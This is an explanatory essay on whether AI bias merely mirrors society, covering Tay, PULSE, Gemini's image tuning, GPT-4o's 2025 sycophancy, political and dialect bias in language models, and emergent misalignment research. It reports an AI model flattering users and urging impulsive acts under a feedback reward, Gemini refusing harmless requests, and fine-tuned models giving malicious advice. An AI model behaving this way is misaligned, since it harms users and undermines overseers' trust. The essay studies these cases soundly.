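Neff and Nagy studied how ordinary users explained what had happened. They collected 1,000 tweets about Tay's behaviour or personality, each from a different person, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016 under hashtags such as #taytweets. They read the tweets for recurring themes, sorted them by wording and tone, and then compared their separate impressions.

They found two broad reactions. In the first, people saw Tay as an innocent victim that others had corrupted. One user asked why Microsoft should apologise when Tay "just held up a mirror to what ppl think is engaging or funny", while others blamed millennials, Twitter or humanity in general. In the second, people saw Tay as a threat and compared it to the murderous machines of the *Terminator* films, or predicted that AI would exploit human weaknesses.

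So some members of the public made the mirror defence on Microsoft's behalf, and more bluntly than Microsoft had. Neff and Nagy point out that the victim theme assumes technology is neutral until users corrupt it, while the threat theme leaves little room for anyone to control technology. Neither theme includes much about decisions made at Microsoft, although a few of the tweets name the company. The study is a limited measure of opinion because it covers people who chose to tweet about Tay under certain hashtags and doesn't report how many tweets fell under each theme. Later researchers have measured blame more systematically.

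Neff and Nagy's own explanation is "symbiotic agency", meaning that Tay's behaviour came from its design and its users together. Their comparison with XiaoIce, which ran on similar technology in China and was by all accounts far better behaved, is good evidence that the users mattered. It also counts against the idea that Tay reflected humanity, or even society, because the people who shaped it were an organised group on one platform. But symbiotic agency describes how an output arose and doesn't settle who should have stopped it.

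### Who could have stopped Tay

The people who set out to make Tay racist knew what they were doing and could have chosen not to do it. They deserve blame, particularly for tweets aimed at a real person, but their guilt doesn't reduce what Microsoft could have foreseen. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* describes Tay's prepared responses to some sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after a police officer put him in a chokehold. Microsoft had therefore expected some users to raise such topics. Twitter's harassment problem was also well known. Quinn wrote that designers who don't ask how someone could use their product to hurt people have failed.

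Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that Microsoft should have expected software that keeps learning after release to do something unforeseen, even if it didn't predict this particular attack. They had warned in 2008 that not knowing what such software would do was no excuse. They think developers of learning software that interacts with the public have an extra duty of care.

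They also propose that people at Microsoft should have monitored Tay during its first 24 hours so that the public saw none of the offensive tweets. That would have required someone to approve each tweet before it went out. Tay produced about 93,000 tweets in its whole public life. If all of them came in the first 16 hours, that is about 97 a minute, which about eight people working at once could have checked at five seconds per tweet. Replies would have been slower and the staff would have missed some offensive tweets, but Microsoft could easily have afforded the staff. Removing the repeat function, or testing Tay with a small group before letting it post publicly, would have cost even less.

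The relaunch is harder to excuse than the launch. By 30 March Microsoft had known for a week what Twitter users would try, and had said it was working to make Tay safe. Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019), in *Tay is you*, write that the new version soon behaved even worse than the first. They conclude that everyone who interacted with Tay shares responsibility for what it did, but that only Microsoft has to account for it. That seems right especially for the second release, because only Microsoft could decide whether to put Tay back online.

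## Image models from 2017 to 2024: is bias a data problem?

In June 2020 someone on Twitter ran a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama through PULSE, a program for sharpening pictures of faces, and got back a picture of a white man. Users had not coached PULSE as they had coached Tay, and asking a program to sharpen a photo is harmless, so nobody could blame the user. Researchers argued about the training data instead. Image models are well suited to that argument because some of their training datasets are public, so researchers can compare the data with the outputs.

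### How PULSE made Obama white

Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, enlarged photographs from 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024. At that scale the program has to supply 4,096 pixels for each one it receives, so it has to invent most of the detail. Earlier programs started from the blurred picture and gradually added to it. PULSE instead searches through computer-generated faces for one that looks like the blurred picture when shrunk, as Duke Today (2020), the news service of the team's university, explained. The search has four steps:

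1. Pick a random set of numbers and feed it to StyleGAN, a face generator from the chip company NVIDIA, which turns the numbers into a face.
2. Shrink that face to the size of the blurred photo and measure how far the two differ.
3. Adjust the numbers slightly so that the difference gets smaller, and repeat this 100 times, which takes about five seconds.
4. Return the face if it matches closely enough, and otherwise report that there is no match.

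The first public version of the code left out the check in the last step, so it returned a face even when the search had failed.

Many faces can pass the check. In The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020), the artist Mario Klingemann said that "probably millions" of faces fit a given pattern of pixels, all equally correct. The blurred photo therefore doesn't determine the race of the face the model produces, and two things could have made a white face more likely.

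One possible source of bias in PULSE is the data used to train StyleGAN. NVIDIA had trained it on photographs from Flickr, and the technology site VentureBeat reported that a partial count had found far more white men and women than Black women. The other possible source is the search method. PULSE searches only a limited region of the pictures StyleGAN can make, because pictures from outside it often look unreal or aren't faces at all. If most of the darker-skinned faces lay outside that region, the search would miss them. It might also find matches less reliably for some groups than for others.

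After the Obama picture spread, Menon and colleagues tested these explanations and added the results to their paper. Changing the region or starting the search from many random points made no apparent difference. They also took 100 photographs per group from FairFace, a collection balanced by race, age and gender, and ran PULSE five times on each. It found a match 79.2% of the time for Black faces, 83.4% for white faces and 90.2% for Latino faces. PULSE matched white faces less often than every group except Black faces, so failed searches don't explain much. The test's weakness is that it counts a white face as a successful match for a photo of a Black person if the pixels agree.

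The remaining possible cause was StyleGAN itself. Menon and colleagues cite a separate analysis of its output, in which 72.6% of the faces were white, 13.8% Asian and 10.1% Black. They think this imbalance is the main source of the bias, and that any program built on StyleGAN will inherit it.

They are probably right, but a generator's bias need not come wholly from its data. The 72.6% figure describes the faces StyleGAN makes, not the Flickr photographs, so it doesn't show whether the generator copied the skew or added to it. Generators of this type sometimes produce too few of the rarer kinds of picture in their training data, a fault called mode collapse, and Menon and colleagues say this may have made the skew worse.

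Klingemann blamed the search method. Using a different one with the same StyleGAN, he got more non-white faces from the same pixelated photo of Obama. A few pictures are weak evidence against the team's own tests, but they show that StyleGAN could produce a darker face that matched the photo. The training data had therefore made a white Obama likely but not inevitable. PULSE can also produce a set of different faces for one photo, and showing users ten instead of one would at least have made it clear that each face was a guess.

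The team's original tests could not have revealed the problem. Forty raters scored sharpened pictures of celebrities for quality, and PULSE got 3.60 out of 5, close to the 3.74 for the real photographs. A realistic white face would have scored well whoever was in the original. Deborah Raji, who researches AI accountability, told The Verge that "the negligence of not testing for this situation is astounding". The team responded to the criticism well by the standards of the time, adding a section on bias and a model card, a short standard document that shows how a model performs for different groups.

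### What LeCun and Gebru disagreed about

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, wrote of the Obama picture that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He added that PULSE made everyone look white because its training pictures were mainly of white people. Training the same system on a dataset from Senegal, he wrote, would make everyone look African.

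Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, answered that she was sick of this framing. "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias," she wrote. She and Joy Buolamwini had shown that commercial facial recognition was less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. In a conference tutorial that month, she said "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math". She thought engineers also had to consider who uses a system and against whom. For instance, a more accurate face recogniser can still do harm if the police use it badly.

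LeCun then denied that he was reducing all bias to data, in an exchange reproduced by The Gradient, an online magazine about AI research. He said he was "absolutely *not* making that reduction", and would have written "only when data is biased" if he had been. His claim was about this one system. He listed five sources of social bias: the data, the features a model uses, its architecture, its training objective, and the way people deploy it. But he thought data had become the main one, because modern networks learn features from raw pictures. Seven years earlier, engineers had designed features by hand and had built their own biases into them.

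Several researchers disputed this. Maxim Raginsky called it "a bold assertion that needs proof". LeCun recommended showing the network each category of person equally often during training, and Alex Rubinsteyn pointed out that this was "also an algorithmic choice". Charles Isbell worried that talk of data "moves responsibility away from the designer of an algorithm", who then has less reason to examine the assumptions in the design.

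El Mahdi El Mhamdi was right that changing a face sharpener's formula changes the faces it produces, even with the same data. He wrote that a sharpener trained on the whole American population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised average error, while minimising median error might make more people look Black. The direction of that effect seems doubtful. Suppose that three of the four faces that fit a blurred photo have a brightness of 200 at some point on the cheek, and the fourth has 100. The value with the smallest squared error is the average, 175. The value with the smallest absolute error is the median, 200, so the darker face has no effect on the result. In this case the median is worse for the minority.

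Much of the anger was about how LeCun argued. He ended a thread of 17 tweets by asking for a "non-emotional and rational" discussion, and critics said he was lecturing Gebru, a Black woman, on her own subject and policing her tone. Others thought he was arguing in good faith and that people had misread him. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020), he wrote on 25 June that he admired Gebru's work and was sorry that the way he had communicated "became the story". She replied that it had become the story because it was part of a pattern of marginalisation. A few days later he left Twitter, asking people to stop attacking her and his other critics.

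LeCun and Gebru disagreed less about the facts than the tone of their exchange suggests. LeCun was probably right about the main cause of PULSE's white faces, and he accepted that other systems could be biased for other reasons. Gebru was right that "biased data" is a poor general account of the harm. They clashed partly because they were answering different questions. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophy paper, separates the *location* of a bias from the *responsibility* for it, and notes that researchers in these disputes often talk past one another. For example, a bias can be entirely in the data while whoever chose the data is responsible for it.

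LeCun's Senegal example works against the mirror defence. If training on other photographs would have produced other faces, the result depended on someone's choice of photographs. NVIDIA chose photographs from Flickr, and Menon and colleagues chose StyleGAN for its image quality.

LeCun's other point is more useful to a company that wants to pass on the blame. He said that bias matters far more in a deployed product than in an academic paper, and that engineers needed to take more care over data than researchers. The stakes are higher in a product, but The Verge noted that many commercial systems use research data and code without any adjustment for race or gender. Engineers and researchers can then each leave the fix to the other, which is the problem of many hands again. Raji objected that research sets the norms for engineers, and LeCun replied that he had never denied it. In 2025 he made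 a remark closer to the mirror defence, saying that humans produce disinformation, "so it's really a societal problem, not really a technological one at this point" (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2025).

### Same data, different bias

The best way to test whether design matters is to keep the data fixed and change something else. Sara Hooker, a researcher at Google, had already done this when she published *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”* (2021) in the journal *Patterns*. The essay argues against a belief she found surprisingly common among researchers, that a model "merely reflects existing algorithmic bias in the dataset".

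Her evidence includes work on pruning, in which engineers delete most of a trained model's internal numbers so that it will run on a small device such as a phone. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, found that pruning barely changes overall accuracy but causes many errors on a small set of unusual examples. In one test, the team deleted 95% of the numbers in a model that identifies blond hair in photographs of celebrities. The rate at which the model wrongly labelled men as blond rose by 49.54%, against 6.32% for everyone else, according to the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021).

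The photographs were the same before and after pruning, so they can't explain the difference between the two models. They do help explain who was harmed, since pruning does the most damage to whatever is rare in the data. Neither the data nor the pruning would have caused the harm alone. The engineers controlled the pruning. They could also have noticed the problem, but only by checking the error rate for men separately, because the overall score looked fine.

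The damage is also avoidable, up to a point. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) found that with suitable training, engineers could delete up to 90% of an image model's numbers without adding bias. The problem persists in newer systems. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) similarly concludes that pruning can make a language model less fair while the quality of its work seems unchanged.

FinRegLab, a research group that summarised Hooker's essay, lists two such choices besides pruning: how long to train the model and whether to use differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can learn from any one person's record. Differential privacy can make the model less accurate for groups with few records, so a developer might adopt it for good reasons and still make the product worse for a minority.

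Hooker insists on design for a practical reason. To correct the data, a developer has to know in advance which characteristic will cause trouble, and then needs complete labels for it and for everything that stands in for it. *Bias in the Machine?* adds that real projects rarely meet these conditions, and that a model may still rely on a stand-in even when they do. Labelling the faces for PULSE by race would have been feasible once somebody thought of it, but labelling a web-sized collection for every trait that might matter is much harder. Changing how the model trains can take less work, so a developer that says it could never clean all its data hasn't shown that it had no other remedy.

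### Fewer men in the kitchen

Researchers had been measuring bias amplification, where a model's outputs are more skewed than its data, since at least 2017. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied a model that recognises what is going on in a photograph, including the activity and who is doing it. It doesn't generate pictures. In the training photographs of cooking, 33% of the cooks were men. When the model labelled new photographs of the same kind, it put a man in that role only 16% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives the change as 33% to 68%. Those figures are the gap between women and men, which roughly doubled.)

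An invented example shows how an accurate model can exaggerate an imbalance in its data. Suppose the model can identify the cook's gender in half of the photographs and has to guess in the rest. Since two-thirds of the cooks in the data are women, it gets the most answers right by guessing "woman" every time. It then labels cooks as men only in the clear photographs, and men's share falls from 33% to 16.5%. The real model was more complicated, but it also relied on common associations when a picture was unclear. Greedy decoding has much the same effect in text, where always picking the most likely word turns a 60–40 split into 100–0.

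Cooking was a more striking example than most. Zhao and colleagues found an average amplification of 5 percentage points across 212 activities, and fewer than half showed any. The effect was larger where the data were already skewed towards one gender. Men were 87.8% of the people tuning something in the training photographs and 100% in the model's labels. For serving, the share of men dropped from 40.2% to 12.2%. A different model and dataset, which covered objects such as forks and keyboards, gave an average amplification of 3.6 points.

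They then corrected the model without retraining it. Their program counted how many men and women the model had labelled doing each activity in a batch of photographs. If the share of men differed by more than 5 percentage points from the share in the training data, the program slightly lowered the score of the overused gender and labelled the batch again, for up to 100 rounds. Labels change first where the scores for the two genders are close, so a photograph that clearly shows a woman keeps its label.

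On test photographs, this reduced average amplification from 4.2 points to 2.5 for activities and from 4.0 to 2.1 for objects. Accuracy for activities fell only slightly, from 24.14% to 24.01%. In the cooking photographs, the share of men rose from 16% to 20%, still well below 33%.

The correction aimed to match the proportions of men and women in the training data, not to make them equal. The developers therefore had to intervene just to make the model reflect its data more accurately. A company that used the uncorrected model and called it a mirror of society would have been wrong about its own product, and the usual objection that corrections impose the developer's values would have little force here.

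### Which comparison shows amplification?

Image generators raised the same issue on a much larger scale. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) tested Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator released that year. They generated 100 pictures for each of ten occupations, using the prompt "a photo of the face of" followed by the occupation, and compared the results with US labour statistics. Their method classed 99% of the pictured software developers as white, while 56% of American software developers identified as white. It classed all the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants as women.

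The pattern also followed job prestige. In the American workforce, cooks are more likely than chefs to be white. But most of the generator's cooks were non-white, while its chefs were white, so it was not simply exaggerating every real imbalance.

Bianchi and colleagues sorted each picture into the category it most resembled, so a face only slightly closer to "white" than to "Asian" counted as white. That may have pushed some of these totals towards 100%. They did the sorting with CLIP, software that is also part of Stable Diffusion and has biases of its own. They also compared the pictures with labour statistics, which describe workers rather than the pictures of workers used in training. If 99% of the training pictures of software developers showed white people, a generator whose output was 99% white would match its data exactly and still differ greatly from the labour market. The study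 shows that the generator did not reflect American society, but it can't show whether the data or the model caused the mismatch.

Bianchi and colleagues also tried prompts that contradicted a stereotype, and these results bear more directly on the mirror defence. When they asked for "a white poor person", most of the faces still had darker skin. When they asked for an African man and his mansion, they got a simple or broken-down house. Google's image search returned photographs of an African man in front of an ornate house, so such pictures existed on the web. A company can't reasonably blame users for a stereotype they explicitly asked it to leave out.

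OpenAI's generator DALL-E did better on occupations. OpenAI had filtered and rebalanced the training data, and requests that named a job produced people with a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had dealt with occupations because researchers had studied them so much. DALL-E still failed on less familiar subjects. When Bianchi and colleagues asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, it showed the disabled person listening to somebody else. Replacing "disabled" with "blonde" removed the problem. OpenAI could evidently reduce a bias it had looked for, so it matters which biases a developer looks for.

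Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion's training pictures with the pictures it generated, which Bianchi and colleagues had not done. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a public collection of pictures and captions from the web, so they could search the captions for an occupation and count the women in the matching pictures. They did this for 62 occupations, and for each one they also generated 500 pictures from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer".

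Their measure of amplification is

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures. Each half of the formula is a distance from an even split. In the training pictures 25% of the engineers were women, and in the generated ones 10%. That gives |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25 = 15, so the bias grew by 15 points. (The formula has a blind spot. An occupation that went from 10% women to 90% would score zero, so Seshadri and colleagues left out any that changed sides.)

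The average across all the occupations was 12.57 points. But the captions didn't resemble the requests. More than half of the captions stated the person's gender, which people tend to mention when it is unexpected. Captions specified the gender of 68% of the female mechanics and only 30% of the male ones.

This matters because someone who types "a mechanic" gets what the model learned from captions with just the word "mechanic". In an example with 100 training pictures of mechanics, 20 show women and 80 show men. (These numbers are invented, but the caption rates applied to them are real.) Removing every picture whose caption includes a gender leaves about 6 women and 56 men, so women make up about 10% of the remaining pictures. A generator that learned those pictures perfectly would appear to have halved women's share from 20% to about 10%.

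For engineers, the match is exact. Women make up 10% of the engineers in pictures whose captions don't mention gender, and using 10 instead of 25 in the formula gives an amplification of |10 − 50| − |10 − 50| = 0.

Seshadri and colleagues made the captions and requests progressively more alike, and the average amplification shrank each time:

| What they compared with the generated pictures | Average amplification (points) |
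|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the requests | 6.76 |
| Captions worded like the requests that also don't state gender | 4.35 |
| All captions that name the occupation, with those captions also used word for word as the requests | 0.68 |

The last figure slightly understates the amplification, because many of those captions specified a gender and the model drew that gender about 98% of the time. For captions that didn't specify a gender, amplification was 2.05 points. Some amplification also remained in the 4.35 average. It was indistinguishable from zero for two of the four requests, but clearly present for the other two.

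This is the best evidence in these studies for the data version of the mirror defence. Stable Diffusion came close to reproducing what it had learned from similar text, and much of the earlier case for amplification rested on comparing unlike things. The result covers only gender, English captions and two versions of one generator from 2022, so it is weak evidence of how skewed current image models are. But it is a reason to doubt any study that counts people in a dataset, counts them again in the output and attributes the whole difference to the model.

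Women made up a quarter of the engineers in Stable Diffusion's training pictures but only a tenth of those it generated when users asked for an engineer, so we can't conclude that it reflected society, or even those pictures. Caption writers usually mention that an engineer is a woman but not that one is a man, and the model learned to associate the word "engineer" on its own with men. As a result, it mostly generated men, even for users who hadn't meant to specify a man.

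A developer could have foreseen this mismatch by reading both captions and prompts. Web captions describe pictures that already exist, while users write short requests for pictures that don't. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to look more like real requests. Users, by contrast, could hardly guess how small changes in wording would affect the images. "A portrait photo of an attorney" gave mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" gave mostly women.

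### When Google's tuning went too far

In February 2024 Google ran into the opposite problem. Its Gemini app had just begun to generate pictures of people, and Gizmodo (2024) described outrage over its images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over its apparent refusals to show white people at all. On 22 February, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that Elon Musk was among the critics who called the company "woke". Google had paused the feature by then.

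A correction by Google led the model to draw German soldiers of 1943 like this. An ordinary collection of pictures would not have done so, and users had not asked for it. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had tuned the feature to avoid known failures of image generators. He wrote that people all over the world use Gemini, and that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see a range of people.

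Raghavan gave two reasons for what went wrong. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also became "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless requests that it mistook for sensitive ones. The first error explains the soldiers and Vikings, and the second explains at least some of the refusals.

This is an unusually direct explanation for a company in trouble to give. Raghavan didn't blame the data, society or the people who posted the pictures. But he said the model "became" more cautious over time, which makes the change sound like something that happened to Google. A model's caution depends on how its developer trains it and what instructions and filters surround it. He also didn't explain what the tuning consisted of. Google might have retrained the model or added words to users' requests before the model received them,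 so an outsider couldn't tell from his account how easy the mistake would have been to prevent.

The distinction he drew afterwards is sensible. If a request doesn't specify what kind of people to show, Gemini should show a range, and if it names a kind of person or a historical setting, the picture should match. Only the first half of that rule involves a real choice of values, since the second is mostly a matter of getting the facts right. Google could have tested the second half before launch by asking for a few well-known historical scenes. Menon and colleagues could have caught PULSE's problem just as easily by trying it on a few photographs of Black people.

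The episode makes the mirror defence harder to use for image generators. Google had changed who appeared in the pictures so much that the results contradicted both the historical record and what the model had probably learned from the web. Because Google had shown it could do this, it could no longer say that the faces in its pictures simply reflected the data. Google stopped Gemini from generating people while it worked on a new version, and Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature came back.

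## GPT-4o's flattery in 2025, and what post-training changes

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become too eager to please. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means that a model flatters its users or agrees with them regardless of what is true or good for them. OpenAI published two reports explaining what had happened, in which it disclosed more about reward signals, tests and the decision to launch than companies usually do. Other researchers have compared models before and after post-training, which helps to show how typical the case was.

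### An extra reward for a thumbs-up

Besides flattering users, the updated model fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company acknowledged that this raised mental health concerns. Lawsuits over users' deaths have since cited GPT-4o's design.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI was already combining several signals, including whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe, and whether it followed the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behaviour. OpenAI wrote that the signals "and their relative weighting" shape how the finished model behaves.

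In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the flattery worse. OpenAI didn't say in its report what the primary signal measured or how much weight the new one had, so outsiders can't work out how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

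Before the launch, the new model did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Like the request version of the mirror defence, such tests are based on the assumption that harm starts with the user, so they were unlikely to catch a model that harmed people by agreeing with them.

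OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and the impressions of a few testers. It launched the model because users who had tried it liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two reports, came out that week and said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch.

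OpenAI didn't blame its users, and wrote that interpreting their feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". The timing also makes it hard to blame society. The flattery arrived with one update and went away when OpenAI restored the old version, while the web stayed much the same. (The newer data in the update mean that the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

### Whose opinions a tuned model gives

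One update at one company doesn't show how much post-training usually changes. A better test is to give a base model and a tuned model the same questions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues did this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), giving nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Thousands of Americans had already answered these questions, so the team could compare each model's answers with those of the US public and of 60 groups within it.

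For each question, they took the probability that the model gave to each option and measured how far those probabilities would have to shift along the scale to match a group's answers. The score is

1 − distance / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group picks the first. A model that always picks the second option scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, and one that always picks the last scores 0. These are the average scores for two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and text-davinci-003, which had been through training with human feedback:

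| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model was closer to poor Americans than to rich ones, and the tuned model, text-davinci-003, was closer to rich ones. Tuning moved the model away from every group in the table, including liberals, though it moved least from them. This seems to be mainly because text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. For example, it approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, though real Democrats disagree about him. Santurkar and colleagues describe the result as almost a caricature of liberal opinion. The effect resembles greedy decoding, except that the training removed the variety.

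AI21's tuned model hardly changed, scoring 0.813 for the poorest group against 0.825 for the untuned version. So training on human feedback doesn't always have this effect, and it matters whose feedback a company uses and how. OpenAI had reported that the raters for an earlier project were mostly young and college-educated, with almost none 65 or older. Santurkar and colleagues point out that this fits the opinions of the tuned models, but they can't confirm the connection because OpenAI had not disclosed who rated its products. Their results cover only American opinion and multiple-choice answers, and the companies had described some of the models so vaguely that a supposed base model may have had some tuning.

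Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models, ten times each. On ten of the tests, most models scored left of centre on at least one measure. The other, the Nolan Test, classed most of them as centrist. On the Political Compass, where each scale runs from −10 to 10, the models averaged −3.69 on economic questions and −4.19 on social ones. Five base models scored close to the centre on nearly everything.

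The base models' near-centre scores don't prove that the lean comes from post-training, because random answers also score close to the centre, and Rozado found the base models mostly indistinguishable from random. On average, 42% of their responses were invalid. The software that sorted the responses agreed with Rozado's own reading only 56% of the time for base models, against 93% for chat models. He therefore calls the base results inconclusive. A follow-up, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), got the same near-centre scores from such tests. Using three other methods, it also found a very mild left lean in base models, so some of the lean probably comes from the pretraining text.

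Rozado's other experiment is more conclusive. He fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained the finished model a little further) on about 32,000 snippets from right-leaning magazines and books and from answers generated for the purpose, and the model moved to the right on the tests. A similar amount of left-leaning text moved it to the left. The fine-tuning took little computing power, so a developer that dislikes its model's politics can change them, at least as measured by such tests.

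Rozado warns against concluding that companies introduced the lean deliberately. It might be a side effect of the instructions to raters, or models might have picked up ChatGPT's views when developers trained them on its answers. In the second case, the model would be reflecting a competitor's product more than society. Lack of intent counts in a company's favour, but OpenAI still accepted responsibility for its model's flattery, which it hadn't intended either.

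### Prejudice that human feedback left in place

Post-training can also leave a bias from the web almost untouched, which is better evidence for the mirror defence. The clearest example concerns dialect. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted an experiment in which people hear the same message in two accents and then judge the speakers. It gave 12 models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, including 2,019 pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The models then predicted what the writer was like, or what should happen to them, from prompts that never mentioned race.

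In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. For defendants described as murderers, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for the first group and 22.8% for the second. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

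To see what human feedback does, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had none, with its successor GPT-3.5. They scored the adjectives that each model associated most strongly with African Americans, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named the group, the average rose from −0.22 to 1.05, and words like "brilliant" replaced words like "aggressive". When the prompt used African American English without naming the group, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance. GPT-3.5's top words for the dialect included "lazy" and "dirty".

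Their explanation is that the web contains both kinds of racism, but developers know about the open kind and remove it with filters and human feedback. Nobody had tried to remove prejudice against a dialect. If that is right, the models reflected society exactly where developers hadn't looked. OpenAI's DALL-E had shown the same pattern, doing well on occupations and badly on disability.

The prejudice doesn't accurately reflect present-day America, though. It most resembled what Americans had told researchers in the 1930s, and Hofmann and colleagues found it more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that such surveys had recorded. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the surveys asked people openly about a named group, and people may hide what they think. The models' hidden associations should be compared with people's hidden ones.

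GPT-3.5 may also have differed from GPT-3 in more than the feedback. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, avoided this problem by doing the post-training themselves, on Meta's Llama 3 8B and on a model from the French company Mistral. They tried three methods of learning from human preferences and several collections of ratings, including a version of one collection that they translated into African American English. The bias against the dialect barely changed. Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3, which had much more post-training, lost some of the bias but associated most traits, good and bad, with standard English. The team used small models and updated only a small part of each, so heavier training might do more.

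Newer models still show dialect bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model to rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. All three had been through post-training, and all rated the standard English versions more favourably. The gap grew when a model saw both versions at once, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. This matters for employers because software that ranks applicants also compares them side by side. In the side-by-side test, naming the dialect mostly increased the bias, the opposite of what Hofmann and colleagues had found. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, extended the work to judgments about housing and to two Nigerian varieties of English, and found bias linked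 to both race and prestige.

A model's bias against African American English may come partly from the web and partly from tools that developers chose. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites findings that automated quality filters remove a disproportionate amount of the dialect from pretraining data, and that the reward models used in post-training are about 4% less accurate on texts in the dialect and often give them lower scores.

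Remedies so far are weak. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to give both versions of a tweet the same scores, which shrank the gap for some traits and widened it for others. A developer can therefore say with some justification that it doesn't know how to remove this prejudice, but it has had no excuse since 2024 for being unaware of it. It can still warn deployers not to use the model to rank people by what they write.

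### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Rozado's fine-tuning changed what he meant it to change, but sometimes a small amount of training changes much more than intended. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer whose code had security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

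Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and tested its limits. They generated sets of 6,000 questions in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with good and bad answers to each. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on either the good or the bad answers, then asked 44 unrelated questions. Training on bad advice in any subject made the model broadly misaligned, while training on good advice did not. For example, when someone needed money quickly, the original model suggested freelance work, but a copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

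Training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more broad misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice. Misalignment also appeared with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for bad answers without showing it any examples of them. But fine-tuning on human-written text produced broad misalignment only under certain conditions, such as when the model was already slightly misaligned, so ordinary mistakes in a dataset may be less dangerous than these experiments suggest.

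Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned copies suppressed them. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that the same pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. On this account, the model learned about villains from human writing, and the fine-tuning made it more likely to answer like one.

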